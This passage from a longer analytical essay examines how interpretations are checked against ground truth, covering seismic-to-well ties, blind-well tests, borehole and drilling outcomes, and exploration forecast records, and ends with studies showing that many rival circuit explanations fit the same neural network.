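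A phase rotation that the eye misses should still lower the calculated correlation. If nothing else changes, a 42-degree rotation multiplies the correlation by the cosine of 42 degrees, or 0.74, so 0.73 would drop to about 0.54. But a small time shift can offset the rotation. In an example from White, a synthetic made with a good wavelet looked much like one made with the same wavelet delayed by 4 milliseconds and advanced in phase by 42 degrees. At 29 Hz, a 4-millisecond delay sets the phase back by 42 degrees, so the two changes cancel. They don't cancel at other frequencies, but the difference is hard to see if the data cover only a narrow frequency range. An interpreter who is free to shift the log by a few milliseconds can therefore get a good match from a wavelet with the wrong phase.

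### Stretching and squeezing the log

Besides sliding the log, interpreters often stretch some intervals and squeeze others until the peaks line up. Each adjustment implies a different speed of sound in the rock. If an interval is made to last 10 percent longer, the implied speed is about 9 percent lower than the log recorded. Burch warns against forcing a match this way because it fills the sonic log with unreasonable speeds.

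Software can do the stretching automatically. In *Automated seismic-to-well ties?*, Herrera and van der Baan (2012) used dynamic time warping, which pairs samples from two traces to minimize the total difference between them. Compared with ties made by hand, it raised the correlation from 80 to 83 percent at one well and from 74 to 80 percent at another. These gains are weak evidence of better ties, because the method searches for the alignment that makes the traces most similar. Herrera and van der Baan advise against using it without a visual check.

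One safeguard is to limit the stretch. Wu and Caumon kept the ratio of logged speed to adjusted speed between 0.9 and 1.2. Agile Scientific recommends no more than five tie points per well, at least a couple of hundred milliseconds apart.

But fixed limits can rule out real corrections. Sonic tools use frequencies of thousands of hertz, while seismic waves are in the tens, and the two can travel at different speeds through finely layered rock. In a well in western Canada that passes through soft coal seams, geophysicists averaged the log over 90 metres to estimate the speed of seismic waves. Near the coals, the estimated seismic travel time was about 1.5 times as long as the sonic log implied, far outside Wu and Caumon's limits. Applying the correction raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.79. That is better evidence than an equal improvement from stretching by hand, because the correction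 came from the log and a theory of layered rock, not from a search for the best match.

Zabihi Naeini and colleagues took the timing from calibrated sonic logs and did not adjust it to improve the fit. If a synthetic made this way lines up in time with the recorded trace, the agreement tests the depth conversion. It would not be a test if the interpreter had stretched the synthetic freely, because they would already have used the trace to decide where the peaks should go.

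### When the same wells supply the background

The low-frequency model, which gives an inversion its slow background trend, usually comes from wells too. At each of those wells, the background is a smoothed copy of the well's own log, so comparing the inverted impedance with that log partly compares the log with itself.

The background can score well even away from the wells. Li, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A Transferable Pretrained 3D Model for Impedance Inversion with Sparse-Well Prior Conditioning*, took a single log from a standard artificial model, smoothed it and copied it across the entire volume. Over five different well positions, the result had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true impedances, although it contained no seismic information and no sideways variation. Impedance in that model follows a strong depth trend that is nearly the same everywhere, and any inversion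 that starts from the trend inherits the high score. For this reason, Zabihi Naeini and colleagues prefer to judge wavelets by relative impedance, which leaves the background out.

In other places, interpolation between wells produces a background that is badly wrong. Sams and Carter, in *Stuck between a rock and a reflection*, describe a field in the Gulf of Thailand where the target rocks are sands laid down in narrow, winding river channels. Interpolating between three wells produced round patches centred on the wells that looked nothing like channels. Interpolation can reproduce a pattern only if the wells are no more than half a wavelength apart. At 10 Hz and a velocity of 3,000 metres per second, the wavelength is 300 metres, so Sams and Carter calculate that the wells would have to be within 150 metres of each other. Wells in the Gulf of Thailand fields are several hundred metres to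 several kilometres apart.

Sams and Carter instead built their background by starting with a simple trend for the shale, running an inversion, marking the places where it indicated sand, and using these to update the background. At one well, the updated background had a correlation of 0.94 with the low frequencies of the log, compared with 0.75 for a background extrapolated from the first well drilled. The typical error fell from 288 to 60, in the log's impedance units.

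The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the extrapolated model had to predict this well from another well's data, while Sams and Carter took their shale trend from all three wells and adjusted the size of the update to match the logs. That adjustment may explain part of the drop in error, but it can hardly explain the higher correlation, since multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change its correlation with another curve. Only a well left out of the whole procedure could show how accurately the method predicts new locations.

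### Blind wells

A blind well is one whose data geophysicists keep out of model building and use only for testing. Li and colleagues had four wells in a real survey. They used one to build the background model and set the overall scale of the impedances, and kept the other three blind. They then compared the background model alone with two neural networks. One network learned only from the first well, while the other had already learned from other surveys and artificial models and was not retrained on this survey.

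| | Blind well 1 | Blind well 2 | Blind well 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background alone: error | 0.184 | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Background alone: correlation | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Network trained on one well: error | 0.209 | 0.142 | 0.127 | 0.159 |
| Network trained on one well: correlation | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Pretrained network: error | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.126 |
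| Pretrained network: correlation | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The errors are fractions of the impedance range. On average, the network trained on one well did slightly worse than the background it was supposed to improve. Li and colleagues think it had learned a relationship between echoes and impedance that held at the training well but not elsewhere. A test at that well could not have revealed this.

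The choice of blind well also matters. The network trained on one well had a smaller error than the background at wells 2 and 3, and its average error was larger only because of well 1. If well 2 had been the only blind well, the network would have seemed to reduce the error. Tests with a single blind well are still in use. For example, *Latent Variable-Mediated Cross-Learning for Few-Shot Acoustic Impedance Imaging* (2026) ranks several methods on field data with three training wells and one blind well.

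A well is no longer a blind test if researchers use it to choose between models, even if no model trains on it. Someone who tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that does best at a well has fitted the model to that well. Li and colleagues did not use any of the three wells to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep.

A blind well may also be held out of only one step of the work. Zabihi Naeini and colleagues estimated wavelets at each of two wells and used them to invert the seismic data at the other. They recommend this because a wavelet tested at its own well "almost always leads to an acceptable result". In their case, wavelets from three methods performed about equally at the other well, so the test supported using the wavelets across the survey but gave little reason to prefer one method. The test well was blind only in that it had not been used to estimate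 the wavelet.

Even a blind log has to be converted from depth to time before anyone can compare it with a seismic inversion. Stretching the log to match the seismic data makes the test less independent, but without careful alignment a correct inversion can score badly. *Seismic Acoustic Impedance Inversion Framework Based on Conditional Latent Generative Diffusion Model* (2025) reports modest correlations at two wells and attributes them mainly to the difficulty of aligning logs with seismic data. That may be true, but misalignment could explain almost any poor result, so the claim needs separate support, for example from check shots.

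### Leaving out one well at a time

Geophysicists with many wells can test each one blind in turn. *Performing a blind well test* (2019) describes a leave-one-out test on 26 wells that removes one well, predicts its sonic log by interpolating between the other 25, compares the prediction with the measured log, and repeats this for every well. If a well has a bad tie, its predicted and measured logs won't match. A plot of predicted against measured values suggests that the logs agreed reasonably well at all 26 wells, but the paper gives no numerical score and doesn't compare the predictions with a simple trend in speed with depth. Such a trend could account for part of the agreement.

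The test is also better at finding isolated errors than shared ones. If every tie in the field were 10 milliseconds late, the predicted and measured logs would move together and still agree.

Wu and Caumon used a related check on eleven wells. They first tied each well separately, and every synthetic matched its recorded trace. But when they extended the logged speeds along the reflectors from well to well, the speeds jumped in places where the rock had no fault, so some of the ties had to be wrong. They then lined up the matching layers across all the wells and applied one common set of time shifts. Because this method makes the ties consistent with one another, consistency between wells can no longer serve as a separate test of them.

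### One line of rock

A log and a seismic survey can differ even when both are correct. AAPG Explorer's *Geological Factors Can Lead to Poor Matches* explains that logs measure rock within about a metre of the borehole, while a seismic wave averages over an area about one wavelength across, often tens of metres or more.

If a well passes through a small lens of sand, the log will show sharp changes in impedance and the synthetic will contain two strong reflections, but the sand may be too narrow to produce a reflection in the survey. A well may also pass through a narrow gap between two wide sheets of sand, so the synthetic shows nothing at a depth where the survey records a strong, nearly continuous reflector.

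A mismatch at a single blind well can therefore come from an error in the seismic model or the tie, a faulty log, or a well drilled at an unrepresentative spot. More wells help separate these causes, because a small lens or gap is unlikely to recur at every well, while a wrong wavelet would affect them all.

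## What happened when seismic interpretations were checked against the truth?

A well shows the rock along a single line, so it rarely settles whether a whole interpretation is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by modelling an artificial structure, so that they know the right answer, as Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) did in *What do you think this is?* They began with flat layers in a computer model, stretched them until one block slid down a fault, then squeezed them so that the block moved back up. Geologists call this reversal inversion, but it is unrelated to the inversion that calculates impedance from a trace. Bond and colleagues computed the seismic section that the structure would produce, printed it and asked 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities to interpret it.

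Only 21 percent recognised inversion anywhere in the section, and 10 percent drew it on a single structure, as in the model. The most common answer, at 26 percent, was thrusting, in which compression pushes one block up over another with no earlier stretching. Smaller groups saw rising salt or mud, stretching alone, sideways movement, or features such as a buried reef.

Bond and colleagues say that 79 percent of participants applied the wrong concept, but that figure includes the 32 percent whose drawings were too unclear to classify. When those drawings are excluded, the share who recognised inversion rises to about 31 percent, and thrusting is still the most common answer.

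Many of the "wrong" answers were also reasonable, because Bond and colleagues designed the section to allow several geologically sound interpretations. They gave participants no location, although many asked for one, and no further data to test their first ideas. The experiment therefore shows how much the interpretation of a single image depends on the interpreter, but it does not measure the error rate of a company that has wells, regional maps and months to work.

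Experience did not help much. Students and people with 15 or more years of experience gave incorrect answers at the same rate, 76 percent. Two of the experienced participants marked the same features as faults, although the model had no faults there. The one who specialised in thrusting called them thrust faults, and the one who specialised in stretching called them extensional faults.

That pair makes the influence of specialism look stronger than it was across the group. Among specialists in thrusting, 29 percent chose thrusting, compared with 27 percent of other participants. Among specialists in inversion, 25 percent chose inversion, compared with 20 percent of the rest.

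### The same structure seen through boreholes

Eight years later, in *Structural model creation* (2015), Bond, Johnson and Ellis gave 19 other geologists data from 11 imaginary boreholes through the same model. This time 69 percent recognised inversion, and 26 percent chose thrusting.

The 2015 paper gives two figures for the earlier seismic group, 23 percent in its results and 21 percent in its discussion, and does not explain the difference. The 2007 paper gives 21 percent for inversion and 23 percent for the share of people who marked all three main strands of the fault, so the 2015 results may use the second figure by mistake. The difference is about eight people out of 412 and hardly affects the comparison.

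The groups differed in more than the data they received, which is a larger problem than the small size of the borehole group. With 13 correct answers out of 19, a standard 95 percent interval for the borehole group's success rate runs from about 46 to 85 percent, which is still well above the seismic group's rate.

People were not randomly assigned to the groups. The seismic group came mostly from universities and the oil and gas industry, while the borehole group was mainly mining geologists who had signed up for a workshop on structural modelling. About a quarter of the borehole group had worked mostly on rocks deformed more than once, which is what inversion produces. Only 2 percent of the seismic group named inversion as their main field.

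The borehole data was also already partly interpreted. Each borehole had its rock units coloured in and its faults marked, with depths in metres, and participants received the slope of the layers at the surface and a list of the units with their usual thicknesses. People with the seismic image had to find the layers and faults themselves, on a section whose vertical axis showed time. Real logs need editing and interpretation before they resemble the data that the borehole group received.

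Bond and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. Someone with a seismic image can trace a bright line without asking what structure it belongs to, whereas someone with scattered boreholes has to decide how each unit connects to the next. They propose giving interpreters the borehole data before the seismic image, but their experiment cannot test this because no group received both.

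Thinking about how the structure developed over time was associated with success in both groups. In the seismic group, 28 people left some sign of having done this, such as a series of sketches, and 24 of them recognised inversion, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. Both people who did this in the borehole group were also right. However, inversion happens in two stages, so anyone who had already recognised it had a sequence to draw, and the sketches may have resulted from the right answer as much as they led to it.

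### A fault seven kilometres down

Drilling tests seismic interpretations of natural rock. The German Continental Deep Drilling Program (KTB) drilled its main borehole in south-eastern Germany between 1990 and 1994, after a large seismic survey in 1989. The survey showed a steep reflector, SE1, which lined up with a major fault at the surface. Harjes and Janik report in *Origin of Reflections from the Altenparkstein Fault Zone (KTB)* that the drill passed through a broad bundle of faults and crushed rock from 6,700 to more than 7,200 metres, in excellent agreement with the predicted depth range.

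This was a real prediction, made from the surface before the drill arrived, but the target was about 500 metres tall, which left a fairly large margin for error. A 5 percent error in the estimated speed of sound would shift a reflector at that depth by roughly 350 metres, and the predicted and actual zones could still overlap.

The borehole evidence was less decisive about why the fault reflects sound. Harjes and Janik calculated a synthetic seismogram from the well logs, which needed heavy editing because the walls of the hole had broken away in places. None of the reflection coefficients reached 0.1, but the synthetic echo was fairly strong. The fault contains alternating bands of crushed and intact rock, and the small echoes from these bands reinforce one another.

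Harjes and Janik also tested two simpler explanations. When they used impedances based only on the minerals in the rock, the echoes were very weak. Their calculation also did not support a single band of crushed, slow rock, which would produce one negative reflection at its top. Their layered model produced a synthetic seismogram that resembled five recorded traces, but they caution that "the fit of the data is no proof of the model", because the recordings cover a limited range of frequencies.

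Later work supports that caution. Zillmer, Müller and Stiller (2002), in *Seismic reflections from the crystalline crust below the Continental Deep Drilling Site*, measured the strength of SE1's echoes relative to the wave that travels directly from source to geophone. They found five structures that would produce echoes of about the observed strength and length: a single sharp boundary, a single thin layer, a few alternating layers, and two stacks of 15 and 30 layers with partly random wave speeds. The borehole logs make the single boundary unlikely, because it would require a sudden change in wave speed of at least 1 kilometre per second and the logs show none that large, but they don't distinguish between the other four structures.

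All the clear SE1 echoes that Zillmer and colleagues found came from parts of the fault at least 3 kilometres from the borehole. Their survey layout could have recorded an echo from the place where the borehole crosses the fault, but none appeared. The logs were therefore taken where the fault reflects weakly or not at all. Harjes and Janik matched traces that also came from some distance to the south-east, and they compared only the shape of the echoes, so their match does not show that the reflection coefficients are the right size.

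The two papers' data on the fault's thickness agree better than their published estimates do. Harjes and Janik calculate that the fault zone, which the drill took 500 metres to cross, is about 400 metres thick. But if a vertical hole takes 500 metres to cross a zone dipping at 55 degrees, the zone is 500 × cos 55°, or about 290 metres, thick. Zillmer and colleagues estimate from the length of the echoes that the reflecting part is at most about 300 metres thick.

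### Twelve kilometres of core

Drilling at the Kola Superdeep Borehole in north-west Russia recovered rock from as deep as 12.25 kilometres. In *Seismic studies around the Kola Superdeep Borehole, Russia* (1998), Ganchin, Smithson and colleagues compared this core with a 38-kilometre seismic profile. Most of the sloping reflectors matched changes in rock type or shear zones. One of the clearest lay at 4.5 kilometres, where the speed of sound drops by more than 20 percent at the top of a fault zone.

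These matches are weaker evidence than the KTB prediction. The crew shot the profile in 1992, after geologists had described the core, so Ganchin and colleagues were assigning reflectors to rocks they knew were there. With enough reflectors and boundaries, some would line up by chance.

The core was more useful for ruling out horizontal dykes (sheets of igneous rock), at least where the hole passes. Many of the reflectors below about 7 kilometres are nearly horizontal, and some geophysicists had suggested that they were such dykes. Ganchin and colleagues report no horizontal layers of any kind in the core, and the layers at those depths slope steeply.

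Ganchin and colleagues instead attribute the horizontal reflectors to fluid-filled fractures. They rely partly on another team's calculation, based on the chemistry of 896 core samples, of how fast sound would travel through the rock if it had no cracks. The speeds measured in the hole were 7 to 8 percent lower than calculated in two zones, at depths of around 7 and 10 kilometres. Aligned mineral grains could lower the speed by at most 5 percent. Near 10 kilometres the drillers also met more water and the highest concentrations of helium, which was not in their drilling mud.

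Vernik and colleagues disagreed after measuring the speed of sound in 12 core samples from the same hole, totalling 15 centimetres in length. They concluded that rock type and texture could explain the low speeds without open fractures. They attributed the horizontal reflectors to changes in the number of amphibolite bodies, which are lenses of dense rock that sound travels through quickly. Core samples cannot easily settle the disagreement, because drilling itself cracks the rock. Researchers agree that many of the small cracks in the Kola samples formed that way, although some look natural.

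### The right depth and the wrong rock

COSC-2, a research borehole in central Sweden, was a stricter test because its scientists published what they expected to find. They drilled it to 2,276 metres in 2020 to study the main detachment of an ancient mountain range, the surface where huge sheets of rock slid over the rock beneath. In *COSC-2*, Lorenz, Rosberg and colleagues (2022) compared the expected rocks with those drilled.

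| Depth | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| About 750–825 m | A slice of black shale, carried up from the detachment below | Black shale in its original position, containing the main detachment |
| About 825–1,250 m | Stacked slices of shale, limestone and perhaps sandstone | Sandstone and conglomerate |
| Strong reflector at about 1,250 m | The main detachment, in black shale | The undisturbed top of old volcanic rock |
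| Rock below that reflector | Mostly granite | Volcanic rock, with no granite |
| Reflectors at about 1,500–2,000 m | Faults, dolerite intrusions or both | Dolerite intrusions, with some deformation at their edges |

The seismic survey correctly showed that something at about 1,250 metres reflects sound strongly, but the scientists misidentified it and so placed the detachment more than 400 metres too deep. Their predictions for the deeper reflectors were more accurate, but also easier to satisfy, because they had named both faults and dolerite, a dark igneous rock, as possibilities.

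A magnetotelluric survey, which uses natural electric and magnetic fields to estimate how well buried rock conducts electricity, had pointed to the correct depth. Black shale conducts well, and the survey had predicted it at about 750 metres. The interpreters reconciled this result with their reading of the reflector by supposing that movement along the detachment at 1,250 metres had carried slices of shale upwards. The idea was geologically plausible, but it meant that the electrical survey could no longer count against their interpretation.

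After drilling, Lorenz and colleagues computed a synthetic seismogram from the sonic log. The seismogram matched the survey well, with strong reflections at both the shale and the top of the volcanic rock. A strong reflection at 1,250 metres fits either account, so only the core could show that the rock there was volcanic and had not slid.

### A sandstone that was not there

In 1997 Chevron drilled well 205/10-5A between Shetland and the Faroe Islands to reach what looked like a turbidite fan, a body of sand laid down by underwater avalanches. The target had the right shape and a moderately strong reflection. Mark, Schofield and colleagues report in *Igneous Intrusions in the Faroe Shetland Basin and their Implications for Hydrocarbon Exploration* that the target was a sheet of igneous rock 90 metres thick.

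Interpreters knew how to recognise the area's many igneous intrusions, but nearly all the known ones were basaltic. Basaltic rock is much denser than shale and carries sound much faster, so it produces very bright reflections. The rock in 205/10-5A contained more silica, and much of it was quartz and feldspar, so it was less dense than basalt and carried sound more slowly. Its impedance was close to that of the surrounding shale. GEO ExPro's *The well that targeted a turbidite but found an intrusion instead* suggests that the contrast with the familiar bright intrusions probably made Chevron more confident that the rock was sandstone.

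Sharper seismic data might not have prevented the error. At a frequency of 22 Hz and a speed of about 2,819 metres per second, a quarter of a wavelength is 32 metres. The intrusion was nearly three times that thick, so the survey could resolve it. However, the survey could not show what the intrusion was made of.

The first rock fragments from the well were rich in quartz, and the team took them for the sand they were expecting. They then cut a core to examine the supposed reservoir and found igneous rock. The team could not tell the two rocks apart from quartz fragments alone, because both contain quartz. Mark and colleagues suspect that other wells in the region have passed through similar intrusions that geologists recorded as sandstone.

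Another well in the same basin missed its target in a similar way. Texaco was looking for sandstone when it drilled well 207/01a-4 in 1990, but it hit a basaltic intrusion 213 metres thick, only 25 metres below the depth where it expected the first reservoir. It drilled a second branch to avoid the intrusion and hit a deeper part of it.

### Hundreds of forecasts

Striking cases like these do not show how often companies are right. Before drilling, a company usually estimates the chance that a well will find petroleum. One dry hole does not refute a 30 percent forecast, but if a company makes 100 such forecasts and 60 of the wells succeed, its estimates were too low.

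Rudolph and Goulding, in *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, compared ExxonMobil's forecasts with the results of its wildcats, wells drilled to find new fields, from 1994 to 2015. They found no overall bias in the predicted chances of success or the predicted volumes. A summary from the American Association of Petroleum Geologists gives a mean economic success rate of about 30 percent for 553 ExxonMobil wildcats. Among the successful ones, the median error in predicted volume was 40 percent in either direction.

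Milkov (2021), in *Critical Comparison of Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes Using Open Source Data*, found that forecasts were less accurate in Mexico. Milkov used public documents on 21 companies to identify 61 wells with known results. The companies had given these wells an average chance of success of 37 percent, which implies about 23 discoveries. In fact, 59 percent succeeded, or about 36 wells.

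The total volume of petroleum in the Mexican wells was 2,403 million barrels of oil equivalent, close to the forecast of 2,346 million, but only because large errors in the individual forecasts offset one another. Most discoveries differed from their predicted size by a factor of two or more, and the extremes were 15 times smaller and 66 times larger. Milkov compared his results with earlier studies from Norway and the Netherlands and sees no improvement in such forecasts over 30 years.

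The success rates in Mexico and at ExxonMobil are not directly comparable, because ExxonMobil's figure counts economic successes, while Milkov's counts geological successes, which may be too small to be worth producing. Rudolph and Goulding also had ties to ExxonMobil when they analyzed its record, since one of them worked there and the other had retired from it. Few outsiders can do this kind of analysis because, according to *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom*, drilling results give companies a competitive advantage and very few analyses of them are published in the scientific literature.

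Whether a well finds petroleum is also an imperfect test of the seismic interpretation behind it. An interpreter can map a structure correctly and still find it empty because the petroleum leaked out or never arrived. In ExxonMobil's record, about half the dry holes failed because the rock did not form a closed trap or the layer above did not seal it. A well can also find oil in a structure that the interpreter misunderstood.

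The ExxonMobil results suggest that seismic data help. Wildcats based on three-dimensional surveys had a success rate 10 to 15 percent higher than those based on two-dimensional ones. Prospects with a direct hydrocarbon indicator, a seismic response that suggests oil or gas itself, succeeded about twice as often as prospects without one. But some of the advantage could come from companies choosing to pay for better surveys in places that already looked promising.

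### Only the promising places

Companies do not drill at random, which biases all of these records. Fewer than one in six of the 390 evaluated prospects in Milkov's data set had been drilled with a known result. The 59 percent success rate describes prospects that companies thought were worth paying to drill, so we can infer little from it about how many of the others contain petroleum.

Choosing the best-looking prospects can also make forecasts seem biased when the original estimates were not. Suppose that two prospects each hold 100 million barrels, and that an estimate for either is equally likely to come out at 60 or 140 million. On average the estimates are right. But if the company drills the prospect with the higher estimate, that estimate will be 140 million three times out of four, and its average will be

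¾ × 140 + ¼ × 60 = 120 million barrels.

The company will then overestimate its finds by 20 percent on average, even though its geologists don't tend to overestimate. Real records are more mixed. In Mexico, international companies overestimated the size of their discoveries, while the state company and local companies underestimated theirs.

Wells also give a biased sample of the rock itself. Mark and colleagues collected data on 251 intrusions from 29 wells in the Faroe-Shetland Basin, with an average thickness of about 15 metres. The sample contains too few thick intrusions because those over about 50 metres usually show up on seismic data and companies avoid drilling into them. As a check, Mark and colleagues looked at a well in a neighbouring basin that had hit 76 intrusions by accident. These averaged 11 metres thick, which suggests that the 15-metre estimate is reasonable, although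 this is only one well.

Scientists drill research boreholes without a commercial motive, but they also select the sites, often because a reflector there is unusually prominent. There are too few of these holes to give an error rate. A single borehole, whether research or commercial, can refute a specific claim about the rock it passes through, as COSC-2 and 205/10-5A did. Many wells together can show whether forecasts are accurate for the kind of prospect that companies drill.

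A company is much less likely to discover a mistake that leads it not to drill. Chevron learned that it had mistaken an intrusion for sandstone because it drilled the target. If an interpreter mistakes oil-filled sandstone for an intrusion, the company has no reason to drill there and may never find the error.

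## Do several explanations fit the same neural network?

Several explanations of the same calculation can fit the numbers inside a neural network, even when the network has fewer than ten units. By contrast, drilling a borehole can settle which rock lies 1,250 metres down, because only one kind is there.

### Two ways to compute "one but not both"

XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "A without B" and "B without A", and return 1 if either holds.

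| A | B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the right output for all four inputs, so testing outputs alone cannot distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate steps. Forcing the "A or B" step to 0 would make the first method return 0 on every input, but the second method has no such step.

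A network's activations do not always show which steps it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on XOR and listed the ways to interpret each neuron. In one network, a neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With the threshold between "on" and "off" set near zero, the neuron is off only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "not both". With the threshold at 0.32, it is on only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "neither".

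A second neuron in the same layer follows the same pattern, so you can label the first neuron "not both" and the second "neither", or swap the labels. The rest of the calculation is consistent with either choice.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively, and tested the two strategies that researchers normally use on larger ones. One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Its usual measure is the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree:

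circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which they agree) / (all inputs)

To calculate a circuit's error, the researchers deleted everything outside it and ran the circuit as its own network. For each circuit with zero error, they then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates' values matched the activations at every step.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Its measure is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, which counts how often the interchange interventions described earlier turn out as the algorithm predicts:

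IIA = (pairs of inputs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs)

XOR has four possible inputs, which make 16 ordered pairs of inputs. Suppose the first run has A = 0 and B = 0, and the researcher copies in the "A or B" value from a second run with A = 1 and B = 0. In the algorithm, "A or B" changes from 0 to 1 and "not both" stays at 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1. If certain neurons hold "A or B", copying their activations from the second run should change the network's output in the same way.

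In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with no error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When the researchers started from algorithms instead, they tried only two, and both fitted perfectly, with a combined 159 perfect placements in the network.

Some of these rival explanations differ only in how they are written. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect placements. Two of them, which amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent, and Méloux and colleagues placed their steps in the same neurons, with on and off swapped. A third formula computes XOR and then needlessly combines the result with "A or B". The circuit-first counts leave out simple swaps of on and off but include real disagreements, such as whether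 a neuron computes "not both" or "neither".

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that used 70 percent or more of the network.

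However, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, with no clear change after that. They had expected networks that computed more gates to use their neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare parts for a second explanation.

A later study of similar networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. Many circuits can run through the same pathway, so the number of circuits can exceed the number of mechanisms.

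Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these can complete a valid circuit from the earlier layers, so the larger network also has many possible explanations. But the part they searched had only ten units, so we can infer little from this result about how the number of explanations grows with network size.

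### Almost separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for different circuits that explain the same behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), using GPT-2, an early language model, and a standard test called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

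They treated the model as a graph of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, connected by edges that carry information between them. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. To test a circuit, they set the signal on every edge outside it to zero and checked whether the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

Two of the circuits scored 100 percent. One had 1,158 of the roughly 32,500 edges and the other had 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the edges that appeared in either circuit. On other standard tasks, paired circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent and scored at least 91 percent.

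Chen and colleagues explain this with a theorem about sums. Suppose that ten edges each add 1 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and that a lead of 3 is enough. Any three edges are then sufficient, which gives 120 minimal circuits, and many pairs of these share no edges. The theorem says, roughly, that if the effects of edges add up and the answer has some margin, a large network will contain several circuits that overlap little and give the same answers. But the model in this toy example has only one procedure, adding up ten contributions.

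In the toy example, you can delete three of the ten edges and the other seven still give the right answer. But when Chen and colleagues deleted the first GPT-2 circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about what guessing between two names would achieve. The deletion removed only 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, so the model should have kept working if the second circuit were an independent route to the answer. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or other parts of the network interfere with the second circuit when they are running.

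Other evidence also suggests that the common edges matter. Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many as they found. They also ran the search 20 times, and 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. If each circuit were a random selection of about 3 percent of the edges, the chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 would be practically zero. Those 11 edges alone scored over 90 percent. They look very much like a common core, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on one.

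Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three edges from the 11, and it scored 86.7 percent by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. They take this as evidence that no single edge is indispensable.

That is true of the single edges, but the pattern does not show three interchangeable mechanisms. The three edges form a chain from the input through two components to the output. Cutting one link in a simple chain does as much damage as cutting two, so the second cut must also harm some other route. When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search found no circuit that did the whole task with more than 80 percent accuracy. The search succeeded only when they split the prompts by the order in which the two names first appear and looked for a separate circuit for each order.

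The test was also lenient. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right one only once, so a circuit that only made repeated names less likely would score perfectly. With another search method, a stricter test produced more similar circuits. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4 percent when they only had to get the task right, and 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues think the stricter test keeps edges that are irrelevant to the task. It may also rule out circuits that reach the right name by a different method from the model's.

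### Different circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can differ greatly even when the model computes its answer in the same way. They used the repeated-sequence task described earlier, in which a model has to continue A B C D … A B C with D. They made prompts from four groups of words, ranging from rarer to more common, plus a mixed group. Three samples per group and five models from the open Pythia family gave them 75 circuits. (Niu is also an author of *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.)

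Their search method, ACDC, tests the edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on each edge with the signal from a prompt that has no repetition, and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes. When two edges can substitute for each other, ACDC will probably delete whichever one it tests first. Chen and colleagues found that changing only the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads changed the circuits it returned.

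In the largest Pythia model, two circuits for the same group of words shared an average of 38.5 percent of their combined edges, and two circuits for different groups shared 36.6 percent. Most of the variation therefore came from the search and the sample of prompts rather than from how common the words were. Circuits from different samples of the same group also worked equally well on each other's prompts.

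Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the differing edges by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and adding those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the words for which ACDC had selected the extra edges and by 73.3 points on the other words, so edges that seemed specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

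A test like this could miss differences because it is insensitive. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, switching off attention heads damaged only the copying, and switching off multilayer perceptrons damaged only the recall. In these six, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

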